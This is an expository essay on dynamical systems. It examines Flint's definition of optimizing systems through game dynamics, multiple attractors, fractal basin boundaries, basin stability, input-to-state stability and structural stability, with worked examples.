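Milionis and colleagues obtained a broader result for approximate equilibria, states in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone. In the loop game these states form a thickened loop, which still has a hole when ε is as large as 0.09, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. Small changes to the payoffs preserve the hole, so the result holds for a set of games of positive measure. But it requires every approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent. In almost all of these altered games, the straight-line rule still leads from every starting point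 to an exact equilibrium, which is also an approximate one. The rule's chain recurrent set is smaller than the set of approximate equilibria, but this matters little to a player who only wants to end up near some equilibrium.

The more serious objection to the straight-line rule is that it requires finding an equilibrium first. This is a PPAD-complete problem, and no efficient algorithm is known for such problems. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask for rules that are locally tractable, meaning that players can efficiently compute the direction of motion at each state. They show that the straight-line rule cannot be locally tractable unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm. This is because the direction at any state determines a line that contains the equilibrium, and they give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a given line.

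They conjecture that the same holds for every rule that converges to Nash equilibria in all games. This is hard to prove because a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them, and so would not give an efficient algorithm. They have a partial result for rules with an efficiently computable Lyapunov function. If such a rule existed, finding a Nash equilibrium would be no harder than a class of problems called CLS, in which one follows a falling function until it stops falling, and this would surprise most experts. They also argue that a common type of proof, which treats the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

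### Chain recurrence as the outcome of a game

If play need not reach an equilibrium, we could define a game's outcome as whatever the players' dynamics do reach. Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed using the chain recurrent set for this. By Conley's theorem, every trajectory in a compact strategy space converges to this set, so the set always exists and includes any cycles and chaotic motion as well as fixed points.

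But the chain recurrent set can be too large to be informative. In Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics, tiny jumps let the state move from one closed loop to the next and back, so every pair of probabilities is chain recurrent. The set can also change greatly when the game changes slightly. In the xy game it is the whole plane, but adding Hsieh and colleagues' extra term, with any small positive ε, leaves only the origin and one cycle.

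*Nash, Conley, and Computation* itself raises this second problem. Since learning rules are only rough models of how people behave, an outcome that changes completely after a tiny change to the rule is a poor prediction. The paper recommends Morse decompositions, which group the recurrent states into separate invariant sets and order them by how trajectories can move between them. This solves the fragility but can make the prediction even coarser.

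### Is a pair of cycling players an optimizing system?

The two players in the xy game do not together form an optimizing system on Flint's definition, because a push moves the state onto a different circle and it then keeps moving around that one. Yet each player is an optimizing system if the other's variable is fixed. If y stays at 1, player 1 lowers xy past any threshold, from any starting x and after any push to x. Two optimizing systems can therefore combine into a system that does not optimize.

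This does not happen in Flint's house-building example, because the builders share a blueprint. A potential game formalizes that situation, since a single function falls whenever any player makes progress.

Players who cycle in Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics are not an optimizing system by themselves, but they form one together with a record of the average of p. The recorded average tends to 1/2 from any start with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and after any push that keeps them there. Flint allows targets that concern only some of a system's variables, so the target can be an average of 1/2.

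Hsieh and colleagues' game with the van der Pol cycle satisfies Flint's definition without any record. The cycle is small, its basin is almost the whole plane, and the state returns to it after nearly any push. But neither player is trying to reach the cycle. Player 1 wants Φ to be low, player 2 wants it to be high, and the cycle is a by-product of their conflict. Flint's definition does not require anyone to want the target, so we cannot infer what the participants want from where the whole system goes.

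A designer can also give the players a target state by changing how they move. In the xy game, symplectic adjustment makes every trajectory converge to (0, 0), but at some states it makes players act against their own interests, which Balduzzi and colleagues accept in exchange for convergence. For example, at x = −1 and y = 0.1, player 1 lowers xy by reducing x, but the adjusted rule, with a correction of weight 1, increases x at a rate of 0.9.

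## When a system has several attractors, which one is its goal?

Systems with more than one attractor, such as the double well, are called multistable. Flint's definition refers to a single target set, so to apply it to a multistable system we have to decide which attractors belong to that set.

### Three candidates in the double well

If a system's goal is whichever attractor it is currently heading for, no push can make it miss its goal. In the double-well system, the goal would be 1 at x = 0.2, but after a push from 1 to −0.2 it would be −1. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint writes that a system "dies" when it moves beyond the rim of its basin, which is what this push makes it do. Yet the double-well system converges just as well on the far side of 0.

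For a ball in a valley with several low points, Flint counts all the low points together as the target set. In the double well this set is {−1, 1}, which is an attractor in Conley's sense. The system reaches it from every starting point except 0, and returns to it after any push that does not put the system exactly at 0. Whether this target is too loose depends on what we want from the system. For example, √2 and −√2 both solve x² = 2, but only √2 will do if we want the length of the diagonal of a unit square.

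The attractor with the largest basin is another candidate. By symmetry the two basins of the double well are the same size, but a steady wind that subtracts 0.2 from the velocity breaks the tie. The attractors are then at about −1.09 and 0.88, and the boundary between their basins is at 0.21. If starts are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the left attractor gets 55% of them. If they are spread between −1 and 3, the right one gets 70%. The law of motion does not tell us which range to use. This answer can also assign a goal of −1.09 to a system that is at rest at 0.88 and will stay there. (Weak random noise does favour one attractor in the long run, but according to the barriers between the wells and not the widths of the basins.)

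### Where Flint's program actually goes

Flint states that his program tends to the square root of two from "each representable floating point number". Each pass through its loop replaces the estimate x by

x(1.008 − 0.004x²).

When |x| is below √252, about 15.87, the factor in brackets is positive, so the estimate keeps its sign. It converges to √2 from a positive start and to −√2 from a negative one. An estimate that starts at zero stays there.

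Above 15.87 the factor is negative, so the step carries the estimate past 0. At |x| = √502, about 22.41, the factor is exactly −1, and the estimate would jump between 22.41 and −22.41 forever. Beyond that, each jump is longer than the one before. From a start of 23, it takes fewer than ten steps for the numbers to become too large for the computer to represent.

Between 15.87 and 22.41 the outcome depends on how many times the estimate jumps across 0 before it comes within 15.87 of it:

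| Positive start | Jumps across 0 | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15.87 | None | √2 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | 1 | −√2 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | 2 | √2 |
| 22.12 to 22.35 | 3 | −√2 |
| 22.35 to 22.39 | 4 | √2 |

The bands alternate without end as the start approaches 22.41, each about a fifth as wide as the last. The pattern is mirrored for negative starts.

Only about 1.7% of the numbers in Python's 64-bit format lead to a root, and half of those lead to −√2. The format has as many numbers between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8, so almost half of its numbers are larger than 22.41 in absolute value, and the program diverges from them. Nearly as many are within about a billionth of zero, where the slope is already below Flint's stopping threshold of 10⁻⁸, so the program stops at once and returns its starting value. But if we spread the starts evenly between −22.41 and 22.41, half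 of them lead to √2. The mistake doesn't undermine Flint's wider argument, because the numbers from 0 to 15.87 are still a broad basin for a single target.

### Fractal boundaries

The narrow bands near 22.41 make the outcome hard to predict there, but other systems are much worse. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that systems with several attractors commonly require very accurate knowledge of the starting state if we want to predict the final one. They measured this with an exponent, now called the uncertainty exponent. Let f(ε) be the fraction of starts for which an error of size ε could change the final attractor. As ε shrinks,

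f(ε) ∼ ε^α, where α = D − d.

D is the dimension of the state space and d is the dimension of the boundary between the basins (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022, *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy*).

In the double-well system restricted to the interval from −2 to 2, the boundary is one point, so d = 0 and α = 1. The uncertain starts are those within ε of 0, so halving ε halves their share of the interval. Flint's program also has an exponent of 1. Each jump leaves only one undecided stretch on each side of 0, a fifth as long as before, so the number of bands wider than ε grows very slowly as ε shrinks.

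Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and divide this interval into five equal parts. A state in the second part goes to attractor A, and a state in the fourth goes to attractor B. The motion stretches each of the other three parts over the whole interval, and the rule repeats. After n steps there are 3ⁿ undecided stretches, each of length 5⁻ⁿ. If the starting state is measured with an error of 5⁻ⁿ, the uncertain fraction is about (3/5)ⁿ. The boundary is a fractal of dimension log 3/log 5, about 0.68, and the uncertainty exponent α is about 0.32. Making the uncertain fraction ten times smaller requires measuring the starting state about 1,400 times more accurately.

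In a model of coupled nerve cells, *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) found that the same tenfold improvement required knowing the starting state about 400,000 (10^5.6) times more accurately. For riddled basins, α is 0, so extra accuracy does not help.

More than two basins can share one boundary. For x² = 2, Newton's method, another step-by-step way of solving equations, takes every positive starting point to √2 and every negative one to −√2. When Daza and colleagues applied it to an equation with ten roots, all ten basins had the same boundary. An arbitrarily small error can send a starting point on that boundary to any of the ten roots.

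Gradient descent can have fractal boundaries too. Liang and Montúfar's *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) studies the objective ½(uv − y)², where the program adjusts both u and v. If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and with y = 2 and a step size of 0.004 both follow Flint's program exactly. Their formula for the largest step size that still converges becomes 2/(x² − 2) for large starting values x, which again gives the limit of √502.

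When u and v can differ, the minima form a curve, uv = 2. The region of starting points that converge has a smooth edge, but near this edge, starting points arbitrarily close together can lead to minima with very different values of u and v, or to the point (0, 0), which is not a minimum. Adding a penalty for large u and v makes the edge fractal, with an estimated dimension of 1.249. Liang and Montúfar also observed chaotic behaviour in deep neural networks trained on real data. These effects occur when the step size is close to the largest at which training converges, and training with smaller steps is much more stable.

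### Neighbouring starts in lens design

Lens designers face the same problem. They choose surface curvatures by minimizing a merit function, which measures how badly the lens focuses. The main example in *Instabilities and fractal basins of attraction in optical system optimization* (van Turnhout and Bociort, 2009) is a pair of lenses with two adjustable curvatures, whose merit function has four or five local minima, depending on the software. The worst minimum is about 100 times worse than the best.

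The researchers first followed the slope of the merit function downhill in very small steps, which gave compact basins with smooth boundaries. They then tried design programs that take much longer steps for speed. In some regions the basins were finely interwoven, and four starting points very close together led to four different minima. The paths moved apart chaotically at first and only later began to converge.

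The basins were also interwoven in a practical problem with seven variables. The desired design had a merit function value about 30 times lower than those of the two alternatives, but small changes in the starting point could lead to any of the three.

As evidence of a fractal structure, the researchers estimated that the basins in the two-variable example have dimensions between 1.16 and 1.89. These estimates are less convincing than the four paths because they are for the basins, not the boundaries, and a basin that contains even a small solid patch has a dimension of exactly 2. They probably reflect the range of grid sizes used.

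Shortening the steps made the boundaries smooth again, but the optimization took about 20 times as long. The merit function did not change, so the complicated basins came from the steps the programs took. If a system's goal is the attractor it is heading for, two programs that minimize the same function from the same start can have different goals.

### When many attractors are the purpose

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as attractors. It starts from a damaged pattern and, if all goes well, moves to the stored pattern that the damaged one came from. In a simple version, N units each have the value 1 or −1. To store a pattern ξ, we connect units i and j with strength ξᵢξⱼ/N, which is known as Hebb's rule. At each step every unit takes the sign of the sum of all the units' values, weighted by its connections to them. For unit i this sum is

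Σⱼ ξᵢξⱼsⱼ/N = ξᵢm, where m = Σⱼ ξⱼsⱼ/N

and sⱼ is the present value of unit j. If more than half the units agree with the pattern, m is positive and one step restores the pattern completely. If fewer than half agree, the network goes to the pattern's negative, which is also an attractor. To store several patterns we add up their connection strengths, although the patterns then interfere with one another.

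This network's purpose is to return each damaged pattern to its own original, so it concerns how the starting states are divided among the attractors. None of the three candidates describes this purpose well. A pattern with a very large basin would be a defect, because damaged versions of other patterns would also lead to it. The set of all stored patterns is too loose a target, because a network that settled into the same pattern from every input would always reach that set.

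### How secure is the attractor we want?

People often know which attractor they want and need to know how easily the system could leave it. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring this by basin stability, the fraction of starting states in a chosen region that lead to the attractor. We can estimate it by simulating the system from T random starting states in that region and counting how many reach the attractor. If the true fraction is S, the standard error of the estimate is √(S(1 − S)/T), which is below 0.023 for T = 500, however many variables the system has.

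One of their examples is a simple model of the Amazon, where trees help to produce the rain they need. The fraction C of land under forest follows

dC/dt = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above a threshold, and dC/dt = −xC otherwise,

where r is the rate of growth and x the rate of death. With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8, and small deviations shrink at the rate r − x = 0.8. A drier climate raises the threshold. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the basin stability of the forest falls from 80% to 30% of all values of C, but small deviations still shrink at the same rate. Linearization therefore gives no warning that the forest has become much easier to destroy.

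Menck and colleagues also simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators, each linked to eight others on average. Under linear analysis, the oscillators' synchronized state becomes more stable as the links become more random, but its basin stability fell roughly exponentially. They conjecture that this is why power grids and neural networks are more regular than would be best for linear stability.

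Basin stability depends on the chosen region, as the widths of the basins did in the double well. It also ignores the basin's shape. Daza and colleagues compare a basin that is one disc with a basin made of many small discs of the same total area. Both have the same basin stability, but with 100 small discs the boundary is ten times as long, so a small push can move many more states across it.

### Moving a system to another attractor

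Pushing a system's state anywhere into another attractor's basin is enough to move the system to that attractor, because its own dynamics then take it there. *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (Cornelius, Kath and Motter, 2013) applies this idea to networks in which only some pushes are possible. For example, a drug might be able to suppress certain genes but not activate them. A suitable push exists exactly when at least one state that the allowed pushes can reach lies in the target's basin.

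Mapping the whole basin is impractical in a large network, so their method searches for one suitable push. It simulates the trajectory from the present state and finds when it comes closest to the target. It then uses linearized equations to find a small allowed change in the starting state that would bring the trajectory closer, and repeats this until the simulated trajectory reaches the target. The real system receives only the total change, as a single displacement. In test networks where a suitable push was known to exist, the method always found one.

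They tried the method on three models:

- **Leukemia:** In a 60-node model of signals in a type of white blood cell, the desired state is the one in which the cell dies, and the cancer states are those in which it survives. From 10,000 states that would have led to cancer, the method found a successful push for 67%. Changing an average of 3.4 nodes was enough.
- **Power grid:** In a model of the New England grid, 43 of 92 simulated short circuits made the generators lose synchrony. Adjusting only the generators' frequencies could prevent this in 27 of the 43 cases. In one case that the researchers illustrate, resetting every frequency to its target value failed, because it left the generators' phases wrong.
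- **Memory:** A network of 64 oscillators stored the letters of the word "NETWORK". The researchers allowed changes only to the dark pixels of the current letter. Every attempt to move from one letter to the next reached the new letter or a pattern with a few wrong pixels.

Sometimes the successful push initially moved the state away from the target. In the leukemia model, for example, increasing the activity of nodes that are already active in the cancer state could lead to the cell's death. The researchers tested the pushes only in simulations, not on real cells or grids.

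### Has the goal changed, or only the state?

A displacement into another basin changes the system's state but not its law of motion, so the attractors and their basins stay the same. The goal has therefore changed if it is the attractor the system is heading for, but not if it is the set of all the attractors.

If we kick a ball into the next valley, we would probably say that we moved the ball. But if we alter the destination stored in the memory of Flint's vase-carrying robot, we would probably say that we changed its goal, even though this can also count as a displacement. Flint suggests that perturbations of this second type may point towards the concept of an agent.

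A small extension of the double well reproduces the difference. Let x be a position and s a stored destination:

dx/dt = s − x, ds/dt = s − s³.

The attractors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number is x and the second is s. Every starting point with positive s leads to (1, 1), whatever the value of x. So no push to x can change where the system ends up, but any push that changes the sign of s does. In this system, we can reasonably say that a push to x changes the state and a push that changes the sign of s changes the goal.

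In the original double well, x is both the position and the only record of the destination, so there is no such distinction. The memory network is similar, because the units that display the current letter also determine which letter comes next.

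## Does convergence survive disturbances that never stop?

If a disturbance never stops, the state may never reach the attractor, and usually the best we can hope for is that it ends up nearby. Even that is not guaranteed for some attractors to which every starting state would converge without the disturbance.

### A bound with two terms

In 1989 the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability, a definition of robust stability for such cases. Suppose a system obeys dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is a disturbance that can vary with time, and the target is x = 0. In the form that Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, gives, the system is input-to-state stable if, for every start x₀ and every bounded disturbance, the trajectory exists for all time and satisfies

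|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where ‖u‖ is the largest size that the disturbance ever reaches. The term β increases with the distance of the start from the target and fades to zero as time passes. The function γ, known as the gain, is zero without a disturbance and increases with ‖u‖. The same β and γ must work for every start and every disturbance.

For dx/dt = −x + u, the solution is

x(t) = x₀e⁻ᵗ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) u(s) ds.

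The weights in the integral add up to less than 1, so |x(t)| ≤ |x₀|e⁻ᵗ + ‖u‖. If x starts at 10 and the disturbance never exceeds 0.5, then after 5 units of time x is within 0.57 of the target, and the disturbance accounts for 0.5 of that bound. A constant u of 0.5 would hold x at 0.5 forever, so the gain on ‖u‖ can't be smaller than 1.

Input-to-state stability implies that the undisturbed system is asymptotically stable from every start, and that every trajectory eventually comes within γ(‖u‖) of the target, or arbitrarily close to that distance. In 1996 Sontag and Yuan Wang proved the converse: a system with a stable target and such an eventual bound is input-to-state stable. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, calls this surprising, since the eventual bound alone doesn't give a single time by which trajectories must reach it under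 every disturbance.

### Attractors that a disturbance can defeat

Without a disturbance, each of the following systems reduces to dx/dt = −x, so every trajectory converges to 0.

In dx/dt = −x + xu, a constant disturbance u = 2 gives dx/dt = x, so any nonzero state grows like eᵗ. The restoring term −x and the disturbance term xu are both proportional to x, so the restoring term stays smaller however far x moves from 0. But if u never exceeds some number below 1, x still converges to 0.

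The system dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u is much more fragile. With u = 1, x goes from 0 to infinity in about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can prevent convergence. Take u = (2t + 2)^(−1/2) and start at √2. Then x(t) = (2t + 2)^(1/2), because

−x + (x² + 1)u = −(2t + 2)^(1/2) + (2t + 3)(2t + 2)^(−1/2) = (2t + 2)^(−1/2),

which is the rate of change of x.

If u is held at a constant value c below 1/2, the system has an unstable fixed point slightly below 1/c, and any state above it escapes to infinity. This threshold rises as u fades, but the fading does not help because x equals 1/u and so stays just above the threshold. At time 49, for example, u is 0.1, the threshold is 9.90 and x is 10.

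This system can arise from an ordinary piece of control engineering. Sontag starts with dx/dt = x + (x² + 1)v, where v is the control, and chooses v = −2x/(x² + 1), which turns the law into dx/dt = −x. If an error u enters the control, the result is the fragile system above. Adding −x to the control gives

dx/dt = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)u.

The inward pull, 2|x| + |x|³, is larger than (x² + 1)|u| whenever x ≠ 0 and |x| ≥ |u|. The state therefore ends up no farther from 0 than the largest error. The two controllers have the same target and basin, so a description of only the target and basin would not distinguish them.

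Sontag proved that such a redesign is possible for any system on which the control acts linearly, provided some sufficiently regular controller already stabilizes it. The theorem covers errors in the controller's output, but not disturbances that enter elsewhere.

### Small disturbances near an attractor

A compact, asymptotically stable set has some protection against small enough disturbances without any redesign of the system. Zoboli, Astolfi and Andrieu (2022), in *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, trace this idea, called total stability, to Dubosin, Gorsin and Malkin. For every distance ε > 0 there are positive numbers δ₁ and δ₂ such that a state that starts within δ₁ of the set stays within ε of it under any disturbance whose size stays below δ₂.

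The proof uses a Lyapunov function V and one of its level surfaces that lies within ε of the set. On that surface, V falls at some minimum rate m in the undisturbed system, and its slope is at most G. A disturbance that adds less than m/G to the velocity changes the rate of V by less than m, so V still falls everywhere on the surface and a state inside it cannot leave.

In the double-well system with a disturbance, dx/dt = x − x³ + u, we can work out how small is small enough. The most harmful disturbance for a state in the right-hand well is a constant push to the left at full strength, so solving x − x³ = d for the largest size d gives the limits:

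| Largest size of disturbance | Starts that cannot leave the right-hand well | Where these states end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Above 0.010 | 0.995 to 1.005 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.101 | 0.946 to 1.047 |
| 0.3 | Above 0.339 | 0.787 to 1.125 |
| 0.38 | Above 0.523 | 0.630 to 1.153 |
| 0.39 | None | Possibly the other well |

The protected part of the basin shrinks as the limit on the disturbance rises, and disappears when the limit reaches about 0.385. With a limit of 0.3, a disturbance can overpower the system's own motion and steer the state in either direction between −0.339 and 0.339, and also between 0.787 and 1.125. At 0.385 these two regions meet, and a disturbance can then steer the state from 1 past 0. Colonius and Kliemann connect the loss of an attractor under disturbances with mergers of this kind. They also define input-to-state stability for compact sets as well as points.

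If the target is compact and asymptotically stable, the system already stays near it under small disturbances, so Flint's requirement that the tendency survive perturbations adds little. The requirement adds a lot when disturbances are large, because two systems with identical basins can respond to them in completely different ways.

### An objective that sometimes rises

In 1995 Sontag and Wang proved that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a smooth Lyapunov function that satisfies

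dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|),

where α and σ are zero at zero and increase without limit. For dx/dt = −x + u we can take V = x²/2, whose rate of change is −x² + xu, which is at most −x²/2 + u²/2. V can rise while x is small, but it falls whenever |x| is larger than |u|. Under a lasting disturbance, then, the system descends its objective only until it gets close to the target.

For gradient descent, the tolerance for errors depends on how steep the objective is far from its minimum. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, study objectives J with minimum value J* that satisfy

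|slope of J|² ≥ α(J − J*).

They also assume that J grows without limit away from the minimum, that its slope changes at a rate of at most L, and that the step size is at most 1/L. If α increases without limit, gradient descent is input-to-state stable. If α increases but levels off, the bound holds only for errors below some fixed size, a property that they call small-disturbance input-to-state stability. If α is merely positive away from zero, only a weaker integral version holds. Three objectives with their minimum at 0 illustrate these cases:

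| Objective | Slope far from 0 | Effect of a constant error in the slope |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | Grows without limit | Any error shifts the final state by a finite amount |
| √(1 + x²) − 1 | Levels off at 1 | Errors of 1 or more make x run away |
| ln(1 + x²) | Fades to zero | An error of 0.01 makes x run away from starts beyond about 200 |

Cui and colleagues apply their result to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which a program can learn a controller by gradient descent on a cost function. When the program estimates the gradient from noisy data, the errors continue throughout learning. Cui and colleagues prove that learning still brings the controller close to the best one if the errors are small enough.

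Sontag and Wang also showed that input-to-state stability is equivalent to having a margin that grows with distance, meaning that the state converges to 0 despite any disturbance that stays below ρ(|x|), for some function ρ that increases without limit. Engineers use this to decide how often a digital controller must measure the state. Suppose dx/dt = v and the controller wants v = −x but uses its last measurement until it takes another. The difference between the last measurement and x acts as a disturbance. If the controller measures again whenever this difference reaches half of |x|, then x shrinks by a third between measurements, which are a third of a time unit apart. The state therefore converges to 0 even though the controller uses outdated measurements. Mironchenko describes a 2007 theorem of Tabuada that guarantees a minimum time between measurements for rules of this kind, under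 mild conditions.

### When systems disturb one another

One system's state can be another system's disturbance. Mironchenko gives the pair

dx/dt = −x + x²y, dy/dt = −y.

y always converges to 0, and x does too when y is 0. But Tsiotras, Corless and Rotea (1996) give an explicit solution starting from x = 2 and y = 2 in which x reaches infinity at time ln √2, about 0.35. Both variables converge to 0 exactly when the product of their starting values is below 2.

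This could not happen if the x system were input-to-state stable with y as its disturbance. Sontag shows that if one input-to-state stable system drives another, the combined system is input-to-state stable. He uses this to design a controller for a satellite that can apply torque about only two of its three axes. Two variables decay by themselves and drive a third, x, whose rate of change is −x³ plus terms of lower degree in x. The cubic term dominates when x is large, which makes the third variable input-to-state stable, so the satellite stops turning from any initial spin.

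If the influence runs in both directions, the systems can amplify each other's deviations. Consider

dx/dt = −x + ay + u, dy/dt = −y + bx,

with a and b positive. Suppose x eventually stays within a distance X of 0. Then y eventually comes within bX, and x within abX + ‖u‖. So X can be at most abX + ‖u‖, and if ab is below 1,

X ≤ ‖u‖/(1 − ab).

With a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, a constant disturbance shifts x by four times the size of the disturbance. If y stayed at 0, the shift would equal the size of the disturbance. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, deviations grow like e^(0.73t) even without a disturbance.

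The small-gain theorem of Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) extends this to nonlinear systems. Let γ₁₂ be the gain from the second system to the first and γ₂₁ the gain in the other direction. If γ₁₂(γ₂₁(r)) is less than r by a certain margin for every positive r, the coupled system is input-to-state stable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it ignores the sign of each influence. With a = 2 and b = −1.5, the product of the gains is 3, so the condition fails, but the state still spirals into 0.

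The theorem gives one set of conditions under which two optimizing systems form a larger one. It does not apply to the players in the xy game, because either variable can grow without bound while the other stays constant, so neither player's system is input-to-state stable.

### Disturbances with a finite total

A system that fails under a constant disturbance may still cope with one that dies out quickly enough. Integral input-to-state stability replaces the largest size of the disturbance by a total over time:

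α(|x(t)|) ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(|u(s)|) ds,

where α increases without limit. The bound is useful when the integral stays finite, as it does for a single burst or a sequence of pulses that shrinks fast enough.

The system dx/dt = −x + xu has this property. Its solution is x₀ multiplied by the exponential of −t + ∫u, and therefore

ln(1 + |x(t)|) ≤ ln(1 + |x₀|e⁻ᵗ) + ∫₀ᵗ |u(s)| ds.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. If u is 2 for ten units of time and then 0, a state that starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 before it returns.

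*Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, by Sontag, gives dx/dt = −arctan x + u as another example. The restoring term never exceeds π/2, so a constant u of 2 makes x grow without limit, but a disturbance with a finite total can move x only a finite distance. The paper also describes a robot arm that rotates and extends. A standard controller brings the arm to any fixed position, but some bounded, changing commands cause a resonance that makes the motion grow without limit. The arm is integral input-to-state stable, so its motion stays bounded when the commands have a finite total, as that property measures it.

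Not every globally attracting target has even this weaker property. In the solution of Tsiotras and colleagues, the disturbance acting on x is 2e⁻ᵗ, which totals 2 over all time, and x still escapes. For systems that move in steps, however, Cui and colleagues note that integral input-to-state stability is equivalent to global asymptotic stability.

### Dimensions, magnitudes and gains

Flint proposes in *The ground of optimization* to measure robustness by the number of dimensions along which we can perturb a system and the magnitude it can absorb along each. The rough counterparts in control theory are the places where u enters the law of motion and the largest u the system tolerates. But measuring each dimension separately can be misleading. In the pair dx/dt = −x + x²y, dy/dt = −y, the state returns to (0, 0) after a push of any size to x alone or to y alone, but a push of 2 to both at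 once sends x to infinity.

Flint's magnitudes also leave out how long a disturbance lasts and how far from the target it keeps the state. A gain bounds that distance, although its value depends on the units. Input-to-state stability does not depend on the units, and Sontag shows that even nonlinear changes of variables preserve it if they leave the target at 0.

Input-to-state stability, however, covers only disturbances written into the equations. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If a barrier blocks the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint's count of dimensions would reflect this ability, but a gain for pushes on the ball would not.

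Flint places the ball and the ball with a robot on a single scale, from weaker to stronger optimization. Robustness does not always give one order, however. Zoboli and colleagues discuss integral action, in which a controller accumulates past errors and corrects for them. Adding it to dx/dt = −x + u gives

dx/dt = −x − z + u, dz/dt = x.

Under a constant disturbance u of any size, z settles at u and x converges to 0, whereas the original system settles a distance |u| from 0. But under the disturbance sin t, x swings between −1 and 1, compared with about −0.71 and 0.71 in the original system. Which system is more robust therefore depends on which disturbance we expect.

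## Does convergence survive changes in the system's own laws?

Input-to-state stability limits the effect of disturbances that appear in the equations as an input, but it does not cover errors in the equations themselves. These errors are unavoidable because, as the University of Waterloo's *Structural stability and bifurcation* points out, no model can include every cause that acts on a system. The law can also change over time, for instance when a bearing wears out or somebody edits a program. So we need to know whether a system with a slightly different law would still converge, and to what.

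### Structural stability

In 1937 Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced a property they called roughness. Pugh and Peixoto (2008), in *Structural stability*, trace the modern name to Solomon Lefschetz, who chose it for an English translation of a book by Andronov and Semyon Khaikin.

Andronov and Pontryagin considered two equations on a disc,

dx/dt = P(x, y), dy/dt = Q(x, y),

with the velocity pointing inwards everywhere on the rim. Now add small functions p(x, y) and q(x, y) to the right-hand sides. The system is structurally stable if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever p, q and their first derivatives stay below δ in size, some continuous deformation of the disc turns the old trajectories into the new ones and moves no state by ε or more.

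Their theorem gives two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient. First, every fixed point and closed loop must be hyperbolic, meaning that small deviations grow or shrink exponentially in every direction (except, for a loop, along the loop itself). Second, no trajectory may run from one saddle to another or back to the same one. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others, like the upright position of a pendulum.

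The frictionless pendulum fails both conditions. A small swing about the hanging position neither grows nor shrinks, and a trajectory that leaves the upright position swings round and returns to it. Any friction turns the closed loops into inward spirals and makes the full swing fall short of the top. The damped pendulum meets both conditions, since its small swings shrink at the rate b/(2ml²) and slightly more or less friction only changes that rate.

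*Structural Stability*, a set of MIT notes by Orloff, gives a linear example whose coefficients are measured to two decimal places as 6.00, 5.00, 1.00 and 2.00. Deviations grow at the rates 7 and 1, and an error in the third decimal place cannot make either rate negative. The frictionless pendulum's rate is exactly zero, so even a tiny error can make it positive or negative.

Whether a system is structurally stable also depends on which changes we allow. Pugh and Peixoto describe the flow on a sphere that rotates about an axis, where every trajectory is a circle of latitude or a pole. This flow is structurally stable if we allow only changes that preserve area, but not if we allow all small changes.

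In 1962 Maurício Peixoto extended the theorem to flows on compact surfaces such as the sphere and the torus. Such a flow is structurally stable if its fixed points and closed loops are hyperbolic, it has no saddle connections, and no other trajectory keeps returning close to where it has been. The flow dx/dt = 1, dy/dt = √2 on a torus is not structurally stable, because its trajectories never close but a tiny change in the √2 can produce closed loops. Peixoto also proved that structurally stable flows are dense on orientable surfaces (those with two distinct sides), which means that an arbitrarily small change can make any flow on such a surface structurally stable.

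Stephen Smale at first expected the same in higher dimensions. He then found a structurally stable system with infinitely many periodic orbits, and in 1966 he showed that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. So we cannot assume that a small correction to a model with many variables would make it structurally stable.

### Why this is the wrong test for a goal

Structural stability requires the whole pattern of trajectories to survive, including parts that make no difference to the target. Take an oscillator similar to van der Pol's,

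d²x/dt² − (μ − x²) dx/dt + x = 0.

For small μ, averaging over a swing gives dr/dt = (r/2)(μ − r²/4) for the amplitude r. When μ is zero or slightly negative, every swing dies away. When μ is slightly positive, the system settles onto a loop of amplitude 2√μ. The system with μ = 0 is not structurally stable, because even the smallest increase in μ replaces a resting state with a cycle. But if the target is an amplitude below 0.5, the system still reaches it for every μ below about 0.06. At μ = 0.04, for example, the amplitude settles at 0.4.

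Small changes to the Lorenz system's equations leave its attractor chaotic, as Tucker proved, but they generally change which sequences of turns around the two lobes are possible. When they do, no continuous deformation can match the old trajectories to the new ones. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to keep the state inside the ball of radius 40.

Structural stability also requires too little to guarantee that a system still reaches its target. In dx/dt = ax − x³, every positive a gives the same pattern, but the attractor at √a is outside the target "within 0.1 of 1" when a is below 0.81. The ε in the original definition limits how far states move, but only for changes smaller than some δ of unspecified size.

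### Regions that keep an attractor

A weaker property, the persistence of a trapping region, suits goals better. A compact trapping region remains one under any small enough change to the law, so it still contains an attractor. If the inward component of the velocity is at least m everywhere on the boundary, any change to the velocity smaller than m leaves the flow there pointing inwards.

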